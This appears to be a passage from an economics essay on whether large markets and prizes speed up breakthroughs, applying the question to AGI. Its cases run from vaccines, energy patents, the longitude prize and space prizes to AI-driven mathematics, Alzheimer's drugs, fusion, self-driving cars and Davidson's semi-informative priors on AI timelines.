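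Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than a year later, on 2 December. But most of the science behind the vaccine was much older. It consists of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, wrapped in tiny particles of fat. In 1990, researchers showed that injecting messenger RNA into mice could make their muscles produce a new protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way of altering RNA so that it no longer set off a harmful immune reaction. In 2018, regulators approved a drug that used similar fat particles.

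Scientists also knew to target the virus's spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells. They had studied this protein after outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, and had learned how to hold it in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise.

So money and urgency cut the last stage, which normally takes many years, to less than one. This was possible because other people had already spent about 30 years on the earlier stages, most of that time without any prospect of such a large market. If the same virus had appeared in 1990, no prize would have produced this vaccine within a year. According to Byrski and colleagues, Agarwal and Gaule suggest that governments that enlarge a market may also want to reward early-stage research.

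People who expect AGI soon can reasonably reply that AI is now where vaccines were in 2019, with the basic science done and only development left. If they are right, a large prize could bring AGI much sooner. But they need evidence from AI research that the basic science is done, because the size of the prize did not indicate how ready the science was in either 1990 or 2019.

### The number of drugs and the date of the first one

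All these studies count things that happen many times, such as approvals, trials and papers, but the argument about AGI is about how soon something might happen for the first time.

It is possible to get from one to the other with a strong assumption. Suppose the hazard rate of a breakthrough responds to its market just as the yearly number of new drugs does. In the simple patent-race model, the hazard rate is proportional to V^(ε/(1−ε)), where V is the prize, so the exponent is the market-size elasticity. The drug studies then imply a value for ε. Starting from an average wait of ten years, the results are:

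| Market-size elasticity | Implied ε | Average wait if the market is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.19 | 5.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 year |

The lowest elasticity may understate how much market size affects a single breakthrough. An elasticity can be below 1 partly because each new drug takes sales from the others, and this matters less when only the first success counts.

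A more serious problem is that the studies leave out the cases most like AGI, in which nobody has yet shown that the problem can be solved. Acemoglu and Linn calculated the size of a market from what people already spent on the drugs in it, so a disease that no drug could treat counted as having no market, however much its sufferers would have paid for a cure. Dubois and colleagues could not observe revenue for a group of drugs in a period without a new one, so they estimated the elasticity from groups and periods with at least one new drug.

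Both studies also control for the fact that some categories always produce fewer drugs than others, for example because the biology is harder. This helps isolate the effect of the market, but the resulting elasticity excludes permanent differences in difficulty, and people disagree about AGI mainly over how difficult it is.

If the science is missing, the elasticity applies only to the part of the wait after the science arrives. In the earlier example, money could shorten only the last ten years of a 30-year wait. With an elasticity of 0.23, a market ten times as large would cut the total wait to about 26 years.

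## Have prizes and price shocks brought inventions forward?

Drug companies spend a decade or more developing each product, so inventors in other industries may respond differently to a larger reward. Energy and cotton are good tests because an embargo and a war made certain inventions much more valuable within months, for reasons unrelated to the state of technology. Announced prizes resemble the case of AGI because the sponsor names something that nobody can yet do and promises to pay whoever does it first.

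### Energy prices after 1973

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and more than doubled again in 1979–80. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents to test whether expensive energy leads to more energy inventions. He found that it does, and that the quality of existing knowledge also had a strong effect. His 1999 draft estimates both effects.

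Popp sorted energy patents into 22 groups, half for ways of producing energy, for example from sunlight or coal, and half for ways of saving it, such as heat pumps. He calculated each group's share of all successful American patent applications in each year. Using a share removes changes that affect all patents alike, such as a new patent law. He measured the state of knowledge by how often later patents cited each year's patents. If inventors keep citing the solar patents of 1975, those patents probably contained ideas that made further inventions easier.

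When energy prices rose by 1 percent, the energy groups' share of patents rose by about 0.13 percent in the same year and by another 0.46 percent in the next. The total elasticity is about 0.59, within the range economists have found for drugs. If energy prices doubled and stayed there, the share should rise by about half.

Inventors responded quickly, but not for long. The table gives the number of patents in three of the groups, by the year of application.

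| Year | Solar energy | Wind power | Fuel cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| 1974 | 104 | 20 | 26 |
| 1977 | 367 | 29 | 52 |
| 1981 | 208 | 37 | 54 |
| 1985 | 85 | 9 | 54 |
| 1990 | 26 | 6 | 60 |

By the time energy prices peaked in 1981, solar patents had already fallen by more than 40 percent from their highest point. Government backing for energy research was at its strongest in the late 1970s, so a loss of political support doesn't explain the fall. Popp thinks inventors were running out of good ideas. In most technology groups, later inventors cited the newer patents less and less. Fuel cells followed a different course, and Popp thinks discoveries around 1980 made research on them promising again.

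In an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge changed patenting by 6.8 percent, while changes in energy prices changed it by 3.4 percent. Even at the height of the energy crisis, energy prices raised patenting by only about 5.2 percent a year.

Some of the first inventions after 1973 were probably not new. Patents on ways of producing energy rose by about 1.1 percent for each 1 percent rise in energy prices, but most of this increase disappeared a year later. Popp suspects that inventors took existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Californians could already buy solar water heaters in the 1890s, for example. Patents on ways of saving energy rose by a similar amount in total, and this increase lasted. Popp thinks these inventions required new research projects, although they were still improvements to devices that people already used.

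The estimates have two weaknesses. A rising share of patents could mean that inventors moved to energy from other fields rather than invented more in total. The price effect is also only as reliable as Popp's citation-based measure of knowledge. When he replaced that measure with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to reduce the number of energy-saving patents, which he takes as a sign that the citation measure is necessary.

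### Cotton in the American Civil War

When the American Civil War began in 1861, the northern navy blockaded the southern ports that supplied most of Britain's cotton. British mills had to switch to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) used this sudden change to test whether a shortage can influence what people invent.

Hanlon found that inventors responded with new technology that made Indian cotton more useful. As the technology became available, mills could use Indian cotton more productively, so its price recovered relative to that of American cotton. This happened even though Indian cotton had become plentiful compared with American cotton, which would normally lower its relative price.

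The war lasted only four years, so this was a fast response. Inventors were adapting machines the industry knew well. Gins, which remove the seeds from cotton, and carding machines, which straighten the fibres, had been common since the eighteenth century. Hanlon's result also concerns the direction of invention, so it doesn't show whether the shortage increased the total amount of invention.

In both energy and cotton, most inventors could start from something that already worked. Sponsors of prizes often want something that doesn't work yet.

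### The longitude prize

Sailors in 1700 could find latitude from the height of the sun but had no reliable way to find longitude. In 1707 four British warships struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, and well over a thousand men drowned. In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £10,000 for one degree. The top prize was worth several million pounds in today's money.

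One possible way to find longitude at sea was to carry a clock that showed the time at the home port and compare it with local time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock error of two minutes produces an error of half a degree. To stay within half a degree on a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. Good pendulum clocks were this accurate on land but not on a rolling ship.

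John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, finished his first sea clock in 1735 and his fourth, a large watch, in 1759. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, the watch lost about five seconds in 81 days. The officials in charge of the prize wanted more evidence. They paid him £10,000 in 1765, after a second successful voyage and after he had explained how the watch worked. Parliament gave him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80.

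Harrison's watch came 45 years after the prize was offered. The prize surely helped, since it gave him a reason to build clocks for ships, and officials paid him more than £4,000 in grants while he worked. It also encouraged work on a rival method, which used the Moon's position among the stars and became practical in the 1760s. The widow of the astronomer Tobias Mayer received £3,000 for his tables of the Moon's motion.

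But people had wanted a way to find longitude at sea for much longer. The mathematician Gemma Frisius described the clock method in 1530, and Spain offered a large reward in 1598. No clockmaker of that time could have built Harrison's watch, because Christiaan Huygens did not introduce the spring that regulates such a watch until 1675. By the time Parliament made its offer, clockmakers were within a few decades of achieving the necessary precision.

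The economic historian Khan notes that people frequently justify innovation policies with historical cases. These can mislead, because prizes that somebody won are easier to remember. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered £1,000 for a manure as good as Peruvian guano, the bird droppings that British farmers imported at great expense. Demand was very high, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, but nobody won. The prize was small, but sales of a cheap substitute would have earned its inventor far more. Chemists did not learn to make fertiliser on an industrial scale from nitrogen in the air until the early twentieth century.

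### Money or medals

The same society created almost 2,000 prizes, mostly for more modest improvements. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement prizes and innovation*, studied its yearly competitions between 1839 and 1939. They found that prizes attracted many more competitors and that patent quality rose at the same time.

Prizes could look effective just because a society offered them for machines that inventors were already improving quickly. But for some of the century, the Royal Agricultural Society rotated its prizes through types of machine in a fixed order, so the timing of a prize for ploughs, for example, did not depend on how fast ploughs were improving. The effect on patents was especially clear under this system, which makes it more likely that the prizes caused the improvement.

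Medals were particularly effective, and Brunt and colleagues called them more important than money in an earlier version of their paper. Inventors may still have been motivated by income, since a medal was good advertising and probably helped a manufacturer sell more machines.

The two versions also differ on how much of the gain in invention came from inventors shifting effort from other work. Brunt and colleagues conclude in the earlier version that such a shift cannot explain the gain, but allow in the published one that it explains part of it. Either way, the prizes seem to have produced some extra invention, though in a field where inventors already knew how to make working machines.

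Prizes matter less when the market already offers a large reward. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. At first the society refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors with commercially valuable inventions typically chose a patent over a prize. Similarly, even a $1 billion prize would add little to the profits an AGI developer could expect from customers.

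### Two space prizes

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first privately funded team to fly a craft with room for three people 100 kilometres up twice within two weeks. It later named the prize the Ansari X Prize after the main donors. Burt Rutan's company won with SpaceShipOne on 4 October 2004, about three months before the offer expired. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had spent around $25 million on the project, about two and a half times the prize.

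In 2007 the X Prize Foundation and Google announced the Google Lunar X Prize. It offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video, with another $10 million for second place and extra achievements. They extended the deadline several times, but the offer expired unclaimed at the end of March 2018.

Neither goal required new science. An American government rocket plane had passed 100 kilometres in 1963, and the Soviet Union had landed a probe on the Moon in 1966 and driven a rover there in 1970. The lunar prize failed largely because it was too small. SpaceIL, an Israeli team that had competed for it, spent about $100 million on a lander that crashed on the Moon in April 2019. NASA then paid private companies roughly $100 million for each delivery to the Moon. Intuitive Machines made the first private soft landing in February 2024,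 and Firefly Aerospace made another in March 2025.

Here more money probably did bring the result sooner, as the patent-race models predict when engineers know what to do and lack only the funds. But NASA also paid companies as they worked, whereas most of the lunar prize depended on success.

A successful demonstration can come long before a useful product. Richard Branson licensed the SpaceShipOne technology in 2004 to fly paying tourists, but his company Virgin Galactic did not carry any until August 2023.

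### A guaranteed market for vaccines

An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise sales of a product that doesn't yet exist or isn't yet available to the people who need it. Unlike a prize winner, the developer earns nothing for a demonstration and makes money only if countries want the product.

The first large advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which killed more than 700,000 young children a year in the early 2000s. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. A company that joined would receive $7 a dose at first, including a $3.50 subsidy, and would then have to supply further doses for no more than $3.50. The fund could subsidize about 430 million doses.

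Critics, including the sociologist Donald Light, objected that the donors were paying for vaccines that companies had already developed. American children had been receiving an earlier pneumococcal vaccine since 2000. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer supplied nearly all the doses in the first ten years. European regulators approved both companies' vaccines in 2009, the year the donors signed the agreement, so the companies must have done most of the research well before then.

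The criticism is right about invention, but the money wasn't necessarily wasted. The commitment seems to have sped up production and delivery, and perhaps encouraged a cheaper vaccine. Poor countries often waited more than a decade for a new vaccine, because manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay little. But Nicaragua began using the Pfizer vaccine in December 2010, within a year of its US approval. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined in 2020 with a vaccine that cost about $2 a dose.

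The donors had also considered diseases such as malaria, for which no good vaccine existed. They chose pneumococcal disease partly because they wanted to show results soon. This was sensible, but as a result the best-known advance market commitment doesn't test whether a guaranteed market can produce a vaccine that scientists don't yet know how to make.

### A million dollars for a proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. These Millennium Prize Problems are an unusually clean test of whether prizes bring breakthroughs sooner, because the sum has never changed, though inflation has cut its real value by almost half.

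One of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 12 August 2026, Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported that Claude could not prove it but had made significant progress on a related problem. One hundred days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof that he had found with Claude models the company had not released. The prize for a proof was $1 million on both dates, so better AI can explain why the proof came in November 2026 and not in 2006 or 2016, but the prize can't.

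The same thing happened with many other problems, most of which carried no large prize. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the six months before the article appeared in early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

This is over 60 times the average pace of those 34 years. If the speed of mathematics responded to money with an elasticity of 0.5, rewards would have had to grow more than 3,600-fold to produce this jump. The period is short, and the author counted during a wave of results, so the pace may not last. Even if it slowed a great deal, rewards could not have changed enough to explain the difference.

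AI made it very cheap to attempt a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, having tried about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 percent. They put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which would pay a mathematician for a few weeks at most. In the simple patent-race model, this fall in cost is a rise in *a*, which reflects how easy a problem is and does not depend on the size of the prize.

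### What mathematicians work for

The Millennium prizes are weaker evidence about money in general, because mathematicians work mostly for other rewards. Grigori Perelman began posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the seven problems, in 2002. He had worked on the subject since the 1990s, before the prize existed, and he declined the $1 million when the institute awarded it in 2010. The award came years after the proof because of the prize's rules. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution has to appear in a journal or similar publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance.

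In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example of how much credit matters. At his last invited conference talk, he announced a theorem at the bottom of a slide without writing out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks this was foolish, because claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone else to do so.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) lists three purposes for the prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. Getting faster solutions was not the institute's main aim. It has not yet awarded the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and is waiting for mathematicians to understand the proof.

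A million dollars is also a small sum for this kind of work. It might pay a few mathematicians for a few years, and many of them could earn more in finance. If a prize is too small to change what people work on, we can learn little from it about the effect of a prize worth trillions.

The AI companies were not seeking the $1 million either, and the theorems had little commercial value. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expects some of the ideas to prove useful eventually (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). The Association for Human Mathematics' highly critical *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the companies treat such milestones as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build".

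If that is right, a much larger prize did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Companies built these systems partly to sell machine labour, and the systems turned out to be very good at mathematics. This supports the view that a large market can speed up research by paying for better tools, even in a field with almost no market of its own. But the world's wage bill was already enormous in 2000, so its size would not have helped anyone predict a proof in 2026.

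## What happened to other technologies with very large markets?

A treatment for Alzheimer's disease, a fusion power station and a self-driving car would each have been worth a fortune at any time in the past 50 years. Unlike the Millennium prizes, these markets were big enough to attract tens of billions of dollars. As of late 2026, self-driving taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, doctors can slow Alzheimer's a little, and nobody sells electricity from fusion.

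### Alzheimer's disease

Caring for Americans with Alzheimer's and related dementias cost between $305 billion and $450 billion in 2020, according to *Cost of care for Alzheimer’s disease and related dementias*. The range comes from two ways of valuing the time relatives spend on care. The worldwide cost was about $615 billion in 2019, the sum of figures in *Healthcare Complexities in Neurodegenerative Proteinopathies*. No drug maker could collect the whole worldwide amount, but 3 percent of it would be more than $18 billion a year.

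*The Costs of Developing Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* (Cummings, Goldman and colleagues, 2021) estimated that companies spent $42.5 billion on 1,099 clinical trials between 1995 and mid-2021. By then the American regulator had approved only six new drugs for the disease, and five of them treated symptoms without slowing it down. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* cites a count in which 229 of the 230 compounds tested in trials between 2002 and 2012 failed. According to *Therapeutic Options in Alzheimer's Disease*, no new drug arrived between memantine in 2003 and aducanumab in 2021. Aducanumab's manufacturer has since stopped making it.

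The American government's first national plan for Alzheimer's, in 2012, also set a goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025, according to the National Institute on Aging's *NIA and the National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*. Federal funding for dementia research rose almost ninefold, from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to *National Alzheimer's Project* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's list of the goals in the 2025 plan still includes prevention and effective treatment, but without a date.

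Two drugs, Leqembi and Kisunla, now slow Alzheimer's in its early stages. Both are antibodies against amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In Leqembi's main trial, patients who took it for 18 months declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than patients who did not. Clinicians usually consider a difference of one point highly meaningful, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026). Leqembi's sales were roughly $200 million in three months, according to *Sales of Leqembi® totaled 32.2 billion yen in the third quarter 2026* (2026), a statement from BioArctic, the Swedish company that first developed the drug.

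Better drugs may be coming. At a congress in November 2026, Biogen reported that diranersen, which targets a different protein, tau, slowed decline by 38 percent over about two years at one of the doses tested. But this was a mid-stage trial, and higher doses worked less well, which is unusual for an effective drug. At the same congress, AriBio reported that its daily pill missed the main goal of a trial with 1,535 patients.

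The main obstacle was that nobody understood Alzheimer's well enough. Jeffrey Cummings, the lead author of the cost study, says in NeurologyLive's *NeuroVoices* that for years researchers also could not measure whether a drug was hitting its target in the brain. He estimates that companies would have saved $21 billion, about half of what they spent on trials, if they had run such a test and stopped every drug that failed it. Trials are also slow because the disease progresses slowly. Healthcare Economist quotes an estimate of 13 years and $5.6 billion to develop one Alzheimer's drug, compared with $2.5 billion for a typical drug.

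In this case the large market attracted money, which paid for better research tools but did not bring a cure. The tools include a blood test that GAO describes as more than 90 percent accurate, so research may move faster over the next 20 years than it did over the last 20.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would be worth $1.5 trillion at a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. A fusion company could expect to earn much less than that, because its customers can already buy electricity from other power stations and would switch only for a lower price or cleaner power.

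In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1976 American energy officials published a more careful forecast that depended on funding. They expected a demonstration power station to run by 1990 if researchers had as much money as they could usefully spend, by 2005 if funding grew moderately, and never if funding stayed level.

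American funding fell through most of the 1980s, so supporters of fusion can argue that nobody tested the faster schedules. If they are right, the second premise is the weak one in this case. A market worth more than a trillion dollars a year did not attract enough money, probably because the income was too far in the future.

But the better-funded projects have also run late. ITER, an experimental reactor in France that 35 countries are paying for, was due to start up in 2016, at a cost of about €5 billion. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and in 2024 ITER's managers postponed the first experiments with full fusion fuel to 2039. Even then the reactor will not generate electricity. Hot gas leaks out of magnetic fields in ways that early researchers did not foresee, and engineers still need materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment.

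In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Private investors have become much keener on fusion, and by mid-2025 they had put nearly $10 billion into fusion companies. One of these, Helion, has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

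### Self-driving cars

Self-driving vehicles are the closest of the three cases to AGI, because drivers' wages are part of the wage bill. In 2017 a study for the chip maker Intel estimated that self-driving vehicles could provide services worth $7 trillion a year by 2050. Companies had spent roughly $100 billion on the technology by 2022. General Motors alone put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise before giving up on robotaxis in December 2024.

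Progress on self-driving cars looked fast at first. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for the first driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course, and the best entry got about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

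Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It now provides more than half a million rides a week. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

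These numbers are good evidence that the cars are safer on the roads where they drive. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers as a whole kill only about three people in that many miles. Bryan Reimer of MIT also cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the older miles may not describe today's cars. All of Waymo's driverless miles together are less than 0.01 percent of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

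Rare situations have held self-driving cars back more than ordinary traffic has. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Nobody was hurt, and the taxis still run on city streets. But Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, and thought it had fixed the problem.

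Money and persistence produced a self-driving taxi, about three years later than Brin expected and at first only in one metropolitan area. Six years after that, people still do nearly all the world's driving, and Waymo's staff still help its cars remotely when they get into difficulty. A company can automate a job in some places long before it can do so everywhere, and most of the financial reward may depend on automating it everywhere.

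### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing are evidence that concentrated spending can produce major technical achievements, and people who think enough money can solve almost anything often cite them. They are not evidence about markets, because governments paid for both and had nothing to sell.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and within weeks other physicists explained how. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The US Army took charge of the American effort in 1942, spent about $2 billion (more than $30 billion in today's money) and tested a bomb in July 1945.

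In 1942, much about how to build an atomic bomb was still uncertain. Nobody knew the best way to separate the rare form of uranium that a uranium bomb needs, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three methods, as well as reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 its scientists found that their simple design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and they switched to a much harder one. Money helped enormously because it let them try several methods at once. But in 1933, five years before Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Even with the Manhattan Project's funding, scientists that year would not have known what to build.

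When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had only 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But physicists had understood the necessary mechanics since Newton, both superpowers had put satellites in orbit, and American engineers were already developing the engine that would lift the Moon rocket. NASA spent about $26 billion, or more than $250 billion in today's money, and landed two astronauts in July 1969, five months before the end of the decade.

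In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because people smoke less. The main difference from the Moon programme was scientific knowledge, not money, because biologists in 1971 did not yet know what made a cell cancerous.

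As a rough rule, money brings breakthroughs sooner when the science is already there, but this rule is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Fusion researchers in the 1950s thought they had the science. They knew the reaction, they could calculate the temperature it needed, and the hydrogen bomb had released fusion energy on an enormous scale. But they didn't know how hard it would be to confine hot gas in a magnetic field, and they could find that out only by building machines. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, just as the Sun proves that fusion is, but neither shows how much engineers still have to discover.

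### How people choose their examples

Examples used to show that large markets often fail to bring breakthroughs tend to be goals that are still unmet, because a goal drops off the list once someone achieves it. In 2010, obesity drugs would have been an excellent example. The market was huge, companies had withdrawn several products because of dangerous side effects, and the remaining ones didn't work very well. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and it and its rivals are now among the best-selling drugs in the world. Effective drugs for Alzheimer's could also still arrive.

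Lists of successes have the opposite fault, because governments and investors prefer goals that experts already think they can reach. In April 1961 Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun answered that the country had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, and that a crash programme might do it in 1967 or 1968. The first landing came in 1969. Kennedy picked the Moon partly because of advice like this, so we can't use Apollo to estimate how often a rich country reaches a goal chosen for its value alone.

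A fairer test would use a list made before the results were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel check the list in 2002, and it judged that fewer than half of the forecasts had been correct and on time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations that looked likely, so the success rate for innovations chosen only for their value should be lower. The record in computing is encouraging for AI, but most of those forecasts were about faster machines and wider use, which are easier to predict than a machine that can do any job.

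### Davidson's probability per unit of effort

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was one of the earliest serious attempts to build a reference class for AGI. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as cheaply as a person, which leaves out physical work. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much research has taken place and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036.

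Davidson starts from a formula by the mathematician Laplace. After n failed trials, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as one trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success was then 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20 percent by the end of 2036.

The formula is far too hopeful at the start. With no failures yet, it gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the 50 percent with a much lower starting chance, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the results are:

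chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n)

chance of success within the next m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's preferred value of N is 300. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, this gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2 percent. The result would be 12 percent if N were 50, and 1.5 percent if N were 1,000.

To choose N, Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because the list included only successes, he adjusted for selection bias and settled on a 25 percent chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to N = 300. He also checked that the method did not predict too many breakthroughs. If researchers are working on ten transformative technologies at once, and a breakthrough comes less than once every 20 years, N should be more than 100. He calls these arguments fairly weak.

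A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in the 1960s, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, or in the most computing power anyone has used to train an AI system. Both were growing quickly, so each year contained more trials. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020.

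| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1 percent | 4 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 percent more research in total | 2 percent | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 percent more computing power in the largest training run | 2 percent | 15 percent | 22 percent |

Davidson combined the three, allowed for some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. He considered anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible for 2036.

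None of these formulas includes the size of the prize. This is sensible because a prize can bring AGI sooner only by paying for more research or computing power. The model already counts both, so adding the prize would count its effect twice. The person in isolation would also have learned very little from the size of the prize, since human labour was enormously valuable in every one of the 64 years without AGI.

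The prize enters the model indirectly, as a reason to spend more on computers. Davidson considered two possibilities for the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion, and thought the second was plausible only if earlier systems had shown great promise. With middling values for everything else, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. Spending a thousand times as much less than doubles the chance because the model counts percentage increases in computing as trials. A thousandfold rise is only about ten doublings, and falling computer prices were expected to provide almost seven doublings anyway.

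Spending has grown much faster than the cautious assumption. OpenAI passed $100 million with GPT-4 in 2022, 14 years earlier than assumed. But the estimate from the simple version of the model, with one trial a year, has hardly changed. At the end of 2026 it gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years, and it would give the same number if AI had made no progress since 2020. Davidson said openly that he left out all evidence of how close AI is to AGI, and acknowledged that some people consider it the most important evidence. He meant his 8 percent as a starting point, to be revised by anyone who has looked at what AI can do, and the progress since 2020 is a strong reason to revise it upwards.

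Other people have criticised the model's structure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the model treats research as a series of separate attempts, each of which either produces AGI or fails. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. That seems too harsh, because Davidson found that models in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave answers within a factor of two of this model's after a few decades. But the reader is right that the starting chance is mostly a guess, and this guess matters more than anything else in the model.

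In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, another reader argued that Davidson's dates were too late. The reader reasoned that if the number of people thinking about AI forecasts keeps doubling until AGI arrives, most of them will be doing so shortly before it arrives, so anyone thinking about AI forecasts now should expect AGI soon. But people in any growing field could make the same argument. For example, a fusion researcher in 1975 could have used it to predict fusion power by 1985.

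One of Davidson's reference classes was a sample of notable mathematical conjectures, each of which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. At that rate, 100 open problems should yield about 0.3 solutions in six months, but djbinder counted 32 in the second half of 2026. The two samples differ, but not enough to explain a hundredfold gap. A historical rate is a reasonable guide until somebody invents a much better tool, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

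### Valuable technologies that people held back

In all of these cases, people were trying to build the technology. Law, ethics and public opposition can also stop a profitable technology. The research group AI Impacts collects examples in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and has investigated three in detail. Its estimates of their value are very rough.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
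|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Accidents, political decisions, and local protests that became national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion in total for Covid-19, and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards, which get the blame for harm in a trial but not for harm from delay |

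AI Impacts also lists cases that it has not investigated, such as genetic engineering of humans, and genetically modified crops and fracking in some countries. Korzekwa (2023) explains in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the project includes cases where people merely hesitated or were cautious. Many of its examples are therefore delays or local bans, and other countries went ahead.

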